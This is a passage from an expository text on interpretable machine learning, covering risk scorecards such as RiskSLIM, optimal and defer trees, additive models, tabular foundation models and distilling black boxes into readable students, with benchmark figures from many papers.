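A parole board may want a probability instead of a yes or no. RiskSLIM, the program that Ustun and Rudin introduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, produces cards for this purpose. Its card for rearrest within three years of release has five lines:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
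| A prior arrest for a local ordinance offense | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts to a risk by the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of rearrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance offense, gets one point for age and one for having at least two arrests. The total is 2, so the risk is 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of rearrest by e, or about 2.7.

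RiskSLIM minimizes the logistic loss rather than the number of wrong predictions. This loss penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it, which encourages well-calibrated risks. RiskSLIM also adds a small penalty for each line on the card and allows only whole-number points, here between −5 and 5.

This search also relies on bounds. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat surface that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM combines many of these surfaces to bound how low the loss can go, which requires much less computation than working with the loss itself.

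Ustun and Rudin gave the program 20 minutes for each of six data sets. It proved that its five-line card was the best possible on two of them. It ran out of time on the rearrest card, but had shown by then that no other card within the same limits could improve the penalized loss by more than 3.9%. For a spam-detection card, that bound was 27.8%.

### Why rounding a regression does worse

The traditional way to make a points card is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose the weights for three facts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the constant term is zero. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, 0 and 0, so two of the three facts no longer affect the score. For someone with only those two facts, the regression gives a risk of 69%, while the rounded card gives 50%.

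Analysts often avoid this by first scaling all the weights so that the largest becomes 5, which gives points of 5, 2 and 2. Every fact stays on the card, but the scores are now far too large for the risk formula. Someone with all three facts had a risk of 85%, and the new card gives 99.99%.

The rearrest data show both problems. Here the calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of people who were actually rearrested:

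| Method | Test AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number | 0.56 | 7.3% |
| Enlarge the weights, then round | 0.69 | 24.2% |
| Replace each weight with +1 or −1 | 0.70 | 21.8% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.70 | 2.4% |

A board could use +1 and −1 to rank prisoners with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would be badly misled if it relied on the printed risks.

The problem is that rounding changes each weight separately, without checking the effect on the model's predictions. Rounding one weight down may require rounding another up. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* also tested a stronger method that fits 1,100 regressions, rounds each one, adjusts the points to reduce the loss and keeps the best scorecard. This method matched RiskSLIM's AUC on two of the six data sets and came close on most of the others. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking the loss after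 rounding.

Rounding can also leave users with too few cutoffs to choose from. Goel and colleagues (2016) built a model to predict which searches in New York police stops would find a weapon, then reduced it from 7,705 variables to three, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The best CORELS list found at least half of the weapons while flagging well under 25% of the stops. When Angelino and colleagues reproduced the three-variable score, it had to flag over 30% of the stops to find about as many, because none of its few possible cutoffs matched the list's result.

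### Measuring what a short card costs

Massachusetts General Hospital worked with Ustun and Rudin on a card for patients in intensive care, where doctors monitor brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). The data covered 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, and 12.5% of the patients had a seizure in the next 24 hours. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, has six lines:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
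| Brief rhythmic discharges | +2 |
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | +1 |
| Epileptiform discharges, a sign of a tendency to seizures | +1 |
| Any of three specified periodic or rhythmic patterns | +1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | +1 |
| A previous seizure | +1 |

A patient with no points has a risk below 5%, one with three points has a risk of 50%, and one with six or more has a risk over 95%. In cross-validation, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. The doctors could also require that known danger signs never lower the risk, which made the card easier for other doctors to accept.

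They then asked for something quicker to use, with at most four lines and several restrictions on which EEG findings could appear together. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* compares the options:

| Model | AUC in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 26 variables and no rounding | 0.845 |
| 2HELPS2B, six lines | 0.819 |
| Best card with at most four lines, from RiskSLIM | 0.801 |
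| Best card with at most four lines, from rounding methods | 0.745 |

Going from 26 variables to four lines lowers the AUC by about 0.04, which is one of the clearest measurements in this literature of the accuracy lost to interpretability. A team that had only the rounding methods would have put the loss at 0.10 and might have given up on a short card. RiskSLIM's four-line card was provably the best possible on the training data, so the doctors knew that the remaining loss came from their own restrictions. A fifth line raised the AUC to 0.816, but they decided that the gain was not worth the extra time at the bedside.

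The four-line card's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 across the five test samples, so the figures are less precise than they look. They also come from the recordings the team used to build the cards, so a hospital would want to test a card on its own patients before using it.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO ran a contest to predict which borrowers would default and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators instead submitted an additive model, which won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on these data. She and her colleagues later matched black-box accuracy with scoring systems that fit on a single slide.

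Rudin's team entered the contest, so it is not the most neutral judge of the results, but later tests on the same data mostly support its conclusion. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.5% accuracy for one small tree and 71.2% for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, each with a standard error of about one point. Those results also come from Rudin's circle, but the paper's purpose was to improve on single trees, so her team had no reason here to overstate their accuracy.

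### Faster trees, and all the good ones

Proving that a model is the best takes longer as the model grows. On a smaller set of New York police stops, CORELS finished in 0.6 seconds with λ = 0.04, when the best list had two rules. It took 70 seconds with λ = 0.01 and three rules, and about 27 minutes with λ = 0.0025 and six to ten rules. It usually found the best list within about a minute and spent most of the time on the proof. The proof is also harder when many columns are closely related.

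One response is to give up proving that the tree is optimal. LicketySPLIT, a 2025 method, tries every possible first question, finishes each tree greedily, and keeps the question whose finished tree has the lowest penalized error. It then chooses the questions further down the tree in the same way. Looking ahead this far is enough to solve the puzzle of the light with two switches.

Heile and colleagues describe PRAXIS, a program that uses a modified version of LicketySPLIT to list nearly all the good trees. A tree counts as good if its penalized error is within a limit the user sets, such as 3% above that of the best tree. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly completes the tree on both sides and drops the question if the result exceeds the limit. Because the quick completion may not be the best one, PRAXIS can drop a question that would have led to a good tree. In tests, it regularly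 found almost all the good trees while using far less time and memory than exact methods. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of good trees, whereas exact methods can need exponentially more time as trees get deeper or the data has more columns.

A long list of good trees is useful because people often can't state all their requirements in advance. A lender might read a tree and only then notice that it uses a column the law forbids. With the whole list, the lender can filter out every tree that uses that column and pick from the rest without refitting. Rudin and colleagues have built interactive displays for browsing trees this way.

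Other work extends exact search beyond yes-or-no questions. *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Duke dissertation (Zhang, 2026), presents what it calls the first practical method for finding provably optimal small regression trees, which predict quantities. It does the same for survival trees, which predict the time until an event such as death or equipment failure, and introduces a method for predicting several related quantities with a single small model. Zhang concludes that small models can match or even beat black boxes when fully optimized.

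### Where a single small tree falls short

"Can" is the important word in that conclusion, because on many tables a small tree still loses. Heile and colleagues compared a single tree with XGBoost on 17 data sets. The tree trailed by more than two percentage points on six of them and by one to two points on five. On the other six it was less than a point behind or slightly ahead. Their third model, which can pass some cases to a black box, appears in the middle column:

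| Data set | Single small tree | Defer trees, at most 25% of cases passed to XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Poll on healthy aging | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

On spam, the single tree makes over 50% more mistakes than XGBoost, though the gap looks modest. RiskSLIM's five-line card also did poorly on spam, with a calibration error of 11.7%, the worst of the six data sets. These results fit the argument about noise, since people can usually agree on whether a message is spam.

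Multistage defer trees are meant to keep most decisions readable on such tables. Each leaf of the first tree either makes a prediction or defers the case to a second tree, which can do the same. Cases that the last tree defers go to a black box. Training minimizes errors plus a penalty for each split and another for each case that reaches the black box. In one example using bicycle-rental data, two trees with a total of 13 leaves come before the black box.

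After fitting each tree, the program refits the black box and fits the next tree with more weight on the cases that the earlier trees passed on. Other cases get less weight the further they are from that group. Training only on the difficult cases would leave too few examples and encourage overfitting.

With at most a quarter of cases going to XGBoost, the combination came within one percentage point of XGBoost alone on every data set in the table except Rl. It had to send about 40% of cases to XGBoost to get within two points on all 25 data sets in the wider study, and two points is a generous margin for equivalence. Training time is not much of an obstacle, with a median of 55 seconds and an average of about two minutes.

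The trees handle the easy cases and pass the difficult ones to the black box. In an early version with a single tree, the black box's error rate on the cases it received could be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the rest. An applicant whose case is passed on is therefore more likely to be judged wrongly, and gets no readable reason for the decision. An organization can keep every decision readable by replacing the black box with an additive model or another tree, but this may lose some accuracy.

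## Fitting additive models, and what the tabular benchmarks show

When a small tree or a points card is not accurate enough, analysts often try a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM can use every column in a table and give each one a curve of any shape, so it captures gradual effects that a few yes/no questions would miss. But the reader has to study a page of graphs instead of a card.

### One prediction from several curves

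For a yes/no outcome, a GAM has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where p is the risk, β₀ is a baseline, x₁ to x_d are the features and each f is a curve. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome. If the model predicts a quantity, such as a price, the right-hand side usually gives the prediction directly.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a pneumonia patient will need intensive care. The baseline is −2.0. The age curve reads +0.8 at 78, the curve for breathing rate reads +0.5, and the curve for temperature reads −0.3:

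−2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.0

risk = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) = 26.9%

Without the age term, this patient's risk would be 14.2%, so age adds about 13 percentage points. For someone whose other terms add up to −4.0, the same +0.8 raises the risk only from 1.8% to 3.9%. The curves give exact contributions to the log-odds, but reading them as percentage points is misleading.

A sum of one-feature curves cannot make fast breathing count for more in older patients. That takes a two-feature term, a surface that analysts usually draw as a heat map. If the surface for age and breathing rate gives this patient another +0.4, the log-odds become −0.6 and the risk 35.4%. The full formula is then

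log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

where the second sum covers whichever pairs the model includes. Researchers call this version a GA²M.

Modeling even one pair of interacting features can improve accuracy a great deal. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with bicycle rentals, which peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but around midday on days off. A plain GAM has to average the two patterns into a single curve for the hour of the day. On these data, *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) reports a typical error of about 100 rentals an hour for plain GAMs, about 50 for GAMs with pairs, and 36 for the best black box tested.

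### How software learns the curves

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who introduced GAMs in 1986, often used splines, which are smooth curves made from short pieces. Their fitting procedure adjusts one curve at a time to fit what the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the curves stop changing.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees instead:

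1. The program starts from the baseline and calculates the error on each training case.
2. It fits a very small tree to those errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
3. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle many times.
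4. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Since each tree used only one feature, the total is a curve made of steps, which the program can store as a lookup table.
5. It ranks pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and fits surfaces for the best ones.

An EBM is readable because each of its trees is restricted to one feature, while each tree in an ordinary boosted ensemble can combine many. The EBM's steps can follow a sudden jump in risk that a spline would smooth over, but they can also produce a jagged curve.

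A neural additive model gives each feature its own small neural network, trains all the networks together and adds up their outputs. A plot of each network's output against its one input shows everything the network does, so nobody needs to understand its weights. Chang and colleagues fault the original version for having no two-feature terms and for averaging tens or even hundreds of separately trained models. Their NODE-GAM uses a network that imitates decision trees and gradually forces each tree to use one feature, or two in the GA²M version. The GA²M version chooses the pairs during training, so it doesn't need a separate step to rank them.

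The choice among these methods seems to matter less than whether the model includes pairwise interactions. On the eight datasets that Chang and colleagues used, splines, EBMs and NODE-GAM without interactions scored about the same, and the differences were often smaller than the variation between test samples.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

The best-known argument for GAMs comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients.

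Their reason came from a rule-learning program trained on the same records, which had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their risk below average. But a model that used this pattern to send people with asthma home could have killed them. The researchers could delete the rule, but they could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned.

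Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, they got these results:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 |

The GAM also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the doctors could see the term on a graph and remove or redraw it. The fitting method became the basis of the EBM, which Microsoft researchers released as free software in 2019.

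Test accuracy could not have revealed the asthma problem, because the held-out patients had received the same extra care. A model that rated asthma as protective therefore scored better, and removing the term would probably lower the AUC slightly while making the model safer. Reading the model helped here because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous, but they could still miss a false pattern that looks medically plausible.

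### GAMs against boosted trees

A survey from Rudin's group, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), holds that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data. Chang and colleagues' results from the same year mostly agree, as long as the GAM includes pairs:

| Data | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | XGBoost | Best of three black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn (AUC) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
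| MIMIC-II hospital records (AUC) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.854 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 100.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 | 36.2 |

The EBM with pairs at least matched XGBoost on seven of the eight tables and was slightly behind on the bicycle table. A black box was clearly ahead on the two tables where the task was to predict a quantity.

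A later, larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common models on 20 tabular datasets, half with yes/no outcomes and half with numerical ones. The common models were linear models and decision trees, which are also interpretable, along with random forests, two boosted-tree programs and two neural networks. The search for good settings took 68,500 model runs. In the 2026 journal version, Kruschel and colleagues concluded that tabular data show "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

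That is a modest claim. A strict trade-off would mean that interpretable models are always less accurate, so a few datasets on which a GAM matches a black box are enough to refute it. A black box could still be more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a particular dataset.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. It included no black-box models, so its results help only in choosing among interpretable ones. When the outcome was a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression were consistently the most accurate, and properties of a dataset, such as how linear its patterns were, helped predict which method would be most accurate. For yes/no outcomes, there was no stable ranking and these properties gave little guidance, so an analyst has to try several methods.

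The 2026 paper with the bicycle example found a similar divide when it compared GAMs with XGBoost, a black box. XGBoost beat the GAM on 12 of the 14 tables where the model predicted a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 where it predicted a class. Part of the reason may be that an imprecise risk estimate can leave accuracy unchanged, as it did with the four groups of borrowers, whereas any error in a predicted price counts.

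GAMs can also do well when compared with many more methods. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline model called CoGA²M on TALENT, a collection of 300 tables with published results for about 30 other methods. CoGA²M ranked 7th of 32 for both yes/no outcomes and outcomes with several classes, and 11th of 29 for quantities. The paper describes all three ranks as in the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it. The researchers didn't tune the model's settings, so it might do better with tuning.

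However, CoGA²M is hard to read even though it is additive in form. It includes a surface for every pair of features, so a table with 20 columns produces 190 heat maps. The researchers report that a version without pairs did worse on every table they tried. CoGA²M's rank is evidence that pairs of features carry most of the useful information in many tables, but a person could not check the whole model.

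### A test on missing regions

Additive models may have an advantage when new cases differ from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of each table, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing part. That is like training on houses of many sizes and ages but leaving out mid-sized houses from the 1970s. They used a search program to find regions on which a simple model would fail.

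They then compared CoGA²M with LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, on 22 tables. They measured how far each model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, fell between an ordinary test and the missing region. On average, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more than CoGA²M's (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49).

CoGA²M held up better on 18 of the 22 tables, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing. The size of the difference is less convincing, because two tables, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for more than 60% of the total, and the median is only 0.12. The method for choosing regions may also have favored smooth curves. For 28 of the 40 tables the researchers originally divided, the search used a simple model that predicted from nearby cases. Boosted trees also rely on nearby cases in a way, since their predictions stay flat where they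 have no data, so they may well fail in the same regions as the simple model. The researchers also did not test the kind of failure in the asthma example, where a pattern in the training data stops holding.

### Black boxes that need no training on the table

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the most accurate black boxes on most tabular benchmarks. The first well-known one, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It was trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. An analyst gives it the labeled rows of a new table together with the rows to predict, and it returns predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. It uses the labeled rows as context, much as a chatbot uses examples in a prompt.

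The original TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that TabPFN-2.5 can handle 50,000 and a similar model, TabICL, 500,000. Nobody can follow how these models reach a prediction.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared TabICLv2 with EBMs and the boosted-tree program CatBoost on four collections of tables. The figures are average accuracy:

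| Collection | Tables | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | EBM's gap to TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 1.5 points |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 1.4 points |
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 3.2 points |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 5.1 points |

The EBM nearly matches CatBoost on TabArena-Lite and BeyondArena, and is less than a point behind on CC-18. So the older claim that a good GAM can match boosted trees largely holds on three of the four collections. But both the EBM and CatBoost now trail the foundation model. On TALENT, the EBM makes about 30% more mistakes than TabICLv2.

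The gap is also wide when the models predict numerical outcomes. On 119 TALENT tables, the average error was 0.48 standard deviations of the outcome for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.60 for the EBM.

These figures need caution. The researchers used at most 1,600 training rows from each table, and so few rows probably favor a model already trained on millions of other tables. They were also introducing a rival to the EBM, so they had little reason to get the best performance from it. On the other hand, TabICLv2 is not the newest foundation model. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, reports that LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 beat boosted trees even on tables with over 10,000 rows. On large tables that mix numbers and categories, AIMultiple reports an average AUC of 0.892 for both models, against 0.876 for LightGBM.

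An average gap is also a poor guide to any one table, because the gap may be zero on one table and six points on another. A bank willing to lose two points therefore can't conclude from the TabArena-Lite result that an EBM is good enough for its loans.

### Borrowing from a foundation model

In 2026, several teams tried to make readable models that keep some of the foundation models' accuracy. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the black box still runs at prediction time.

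*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN only to decide which features an EBM should combine. Its method, TabDistill, hides different sets of features from TabPFN and measures how the predictions change. Two features interact if the effect of hiding both differs from the sum of the effects of hiding each alone. TabDistill repeats this for many rows and gives the EBM the few combinations that come up most often.

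On 79 small tables, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features, TabDistill's combinations generally led to better predictions than those from the EBM's usual ranking step, especially when the model could include only a few. The benefit shrank as the limit rose, presumably because either method will find the important pairs if it can pick enough of them. Some of TabDistill's combinations involve three features, which no single heat map can show.

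Jia and colleagues compared six models on tables with quantities and report average ranks of 1.6 for TabPFN, 2.3 for the EBM with four borrowed combinations, and 3.3 for XGBoost. The EBM did well for a readable model but still trailed TabPFN. Because the results are given as ranks, they don't show how much accuracy the EBM gained.

TICL³, a method from Eisenberg and colleagues, still uses the foundation model, TabICLv2, at prediction time. It fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. Adding the two models gives one weight per feature for that case. Across 386 tests, TICL³ was on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat the EBM on all four collections.

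The weights determine the final score, so they are not a surrogate in the usual sense. But they change from case to case, and a person cannot follow how TabICLv2 chose the similar rows. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows the method picks. On ten of the tables, the shared linear model alone was 76% accurate, and adding the local correction, which depends on those rows, raised that to 90%.

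They also ran tests on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered in each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the TICL³ weights scored 0.54 for identifying those features, and the EBM scored 0.46. LIME, a post-hoc method applied to TabICLv2, averaged 0.71, so explanations built into a model are not always more accurate than post-hoc ones about which features produced the data.

KernelICL, from Miftachov and colleagues, makes each prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A lender could look up the earlier borrowers who contributed most to an applicant's estimated 30% risk of default. On 55 tables with yes/no outcomes from the TALENT benchmark, KernelICL's three versions were between 82.8% and 82.9% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the standard TabICL.

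That small loss in accuracy brings less readability than it seems to. In the version with smoothly varying weights, each prediction depends on the equivalent of 29% of the training rows, or about 290 past cases in a table of 1,000. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the average to five past cases, which a person could actually examine, accuracy fell to 81.3%, so the realistic loss is about two points. Even then, the foundation model determines which past cases count as similar, with no explanation of why.

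### When the curves are ambiguous

Even an ordinary GAM can be harder to interpret than its graphs make it look, especially when features are correlated. Suppose a table includes two blood-pressure readings taken a few minutes apart, and high blood pressure adds 0.6 to the log-odds. The model could assign the whole 0.6 to the first reading, or 0.3 to each. It could also assign +1.6 to the first and −1.0 to the second, so that a high second reading appears to protect the patient. All three versions make the same prediction for anyone whose readings agree, so they will have almost the same test accuracy.

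An EBM's small, alternating steps tend to divide an effect evenly between correlated features, which avoids absurd splits but can make two important features look minor. Correlation also complicates repairs like the one the pneumonia doctors made. If a doctor deletes the asthma curve and refits the model, a column for asthma medication may take over its effect. Analysts can examine the curves of correlated features together, or drop one of the columns and check whether accuracy falls.

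Two-feature terms add another ambiguity, because moving 0.5 from the curve for age to the surface for age and breathing rate doesn't change any prediction. Chang and colleagues use "purification", which moves as much as possible from the surfaces back into the single curves. Each model then has only one set of graphs, but this doesn't determine how to divide an effect between two correlated features.

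A curve can also look meaningful where there are no data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found bends in their model's curves and surfaces over ranges that contained no training cases. They draw a histogram of the data behind each curve so readers can see which parts to distrust.

### When there are too many terms

In a plain GAM, one graph shows a feature's entire effect. Once the model includes pairs of features, the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals may be spread over a curve and seven heat maps, and working out what happens if the hour changes from 8 to 10 requires all of them. EBMs used about 15 heat maps on average across the 24 datasets in the study that includes the bicycle example.

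That study proposes replacing the heat maps with conditional curves. The hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off, so each graph still shows a single feature. In a small test, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour and got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heat maps. People with advanced knowledge of machine learning showed the same pattern. Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

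Conditional curves give up some accuracy in return. They closed about a third of the accuracy gap between a plain GAM and XGBoost. An EBM with heat maps was more accurate than they were on 8 of the 14 regression datasets and 3 of the 10 classification datasets.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the shapes of the terms as well as their number. He considers the surfaces that EBMs and NODE-GAM produce too irregular for experts to compare with what they know. BAM adds up 15 terms, each a smooth hill or valley involving at most two features. On the bicycle data its error was 66, compared with 100 for the EBM without pairs and 49 for the EBM with them. BAM was less accurate than the EBM without pairs on four of the six tables, though Koike calls its accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs.

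Other additive designs run into the same limit. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built a neural network that adds up learned features and describes each one with a short rule. It uses about three features on average to classify an email as spam, and it scores 0.948 on a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms, close to XGBoost's 0.957. It needs about 115 features per decision to classify forest cover, and still scores only 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942. The rules are also incomplete, since each one in the spam model covers only 31% to 56% of the training emails that strongly activate its feature.

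## Training a readable student on a black-box teacher

A foundation model can pick which features an additive model should combine, and it can also supply the answers from which a small tree or an additive model learns. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs in this way is called distillation, and any black box can be the teacher. Only the student makes predictions afterwards, so if the student is readable, every prediction is too. If the student also predicts better than the same kind of model fitted directly to the data, then some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from the readable form actually came from the fitting.

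### The procedure

1. Train the black box on the labeled data.
2. Collect inputs for it to label. They can be the training cases, new cases with unknown outcomes, or artificial cases.
3. Record the teacher's probability for each input, such as 0.83, instead of a plain yes or no.
4. Fit the student to those probabilities, often mixed with the true outcomes.
5. Test the student on held-out cases for accuracy on the true outcomes and for fidelity to the teacher.

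A student's accuracy can differ from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with its teacher. In one experiment described below, a tree agreed with its teacher on 85.7% of test cases but was right on 87.6%. The teacher was right on 90.6%, so the tree must have been right in about two-fifths of their disagreements. To tell whether the teacher helped, the analyst also needs the test score of the same kind of model fitted directly to the data.

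### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Suppose ten borrowers in the training data reach the same leaf of a tree, and each has a true default risk of 0.7. The tree sees only whether each one defaulted, so its estimate of the risk has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145

The leaf's estimated risk could easily be 0.55 or 0.85. In about 5% of samples, fewer than half of the ten borrowers default, and the leaf predicts the wrong outcome. A good teacher might be off by only 0.05, so its probability is a better target than the ten labels. It is more precise because it learns from similar borrowers in other leaves or, if it is a foundation model, from its training on other tables.

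This advantage shrinks with more data. With 84 borrowers in the leaf, the standard error of the labels also falls to 0.05, and with 1,000 it is below 0.015. If the teacher makes the same mistake about all of these borrowers, adding more of them doesn't average it out. Distillation should therefore help most when the student has few cases for each number it must estimate.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana give further reasons why a student can be more accurate than the same model trained directly on the data. The teacher may correct some wrong labels. Real outcomes may also depend on facts missing from the data, whereas the teacher's outputs depend only on columns that are also available to the student. The teacher can also label any number of artificial cases, which helps in choosing questions deep in a tree, where few training cases remain.

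Even a perfect teacher can't make up for a student whose form is too limited. If the teacher predicts the light with two switches perfectly, a student that adds up one term per switch will still give every case a 50% chance of the light being on. Similarly, the linear model that TICL³ fits to a foundation model's predictions did much worse on some tables without its local corrections.

The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. If a network had learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients, its student would learn the same error, although a doctor reading the student could at least see it.

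### From TREPAN to soft decision trees

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. An ordinary tree method has fewer cases to work with at each deeper level. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question in the tree, and when it has too few real cases, it adds artificial ones that fit the earlier answers on that branch. It expands the branch where another question could most increase the tree's fidelity to the network, and in the paper's experiments it stopped at 15 questions.

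Ten years later, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used the same idea to make models smaller, which they called model compression. By Ba and Caruana's account, their small neural networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles they imitated and were often just as accurate. These students needed little computation to run but were not readable. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed the approach further and gave it its current name, distillation.

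Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, returned to trees. Each question in a soft tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which gives a probability of going left or right. The prediction comes from the leaf that the case is most likely to reach. The table combines their results with TREPAN's:

| Task | Tree fitted directly | Tree fitted to the teacher | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
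|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (TREPAN) | 71.0% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 80% |
| Congressional votes (TREPAN) | 89.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 53% |
| Gene promoters (TREPAN) | 84.4% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 52% |
| Protein-coding DNA (TREPAN) | 90.3% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 29% |
| Handwritten digits (soft tree) | 94.5% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 49% |
| Capital letters (soft tree) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

Training on a teacher improved the students' accuracy on all six tasks, but every student remained less accurate than its teacher. TREPAN's trees were also smaller than the directly fitted ones. On the DNA task, TREPAN used 10 questions and the direct method used 155, though some of TREPAN's questions combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three".

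TREPAN's gains may come partly from a weak baseline, since the trees trained directly on the data were fitted with C4.5, a greedy algorithm. A modern method that searches over whole trees might have closed some of the gap without a teacher. Frosst and Hinton's comparison is cleaner because they trained the same kind of tree with and without the teacher.

Their trees are much harder to read, however. The digit tree is eight levels deep, so each image passes through eight sets of 784 pixel weights, or 6,272 weights. People can view each set as a picture. In a smaller tree, one set detected the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. But nobody could check thousands of weights by hand, so the tree is readable only in a loose sense.

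### Copying a forest exactly

In 1996, Breiman and Nong Shang used a tree ensemble to generate data and fitted a single "born-again" tree to it. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer set the stricter goal of finding the smallest tree that gives the same answer as a random forest on every possible input. A forest's answer can change only at its trees' cut points, which divide the inputs into a finite number of boxes. Their program finds the smallest tree for small groups of boxes and reuses those results for larger groups.

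An exact copy loses no accuracy, but it can be enormous. Many of its branches cover combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training cases on one side:

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact copy of least depth | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of the forest | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
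| FICO loans | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
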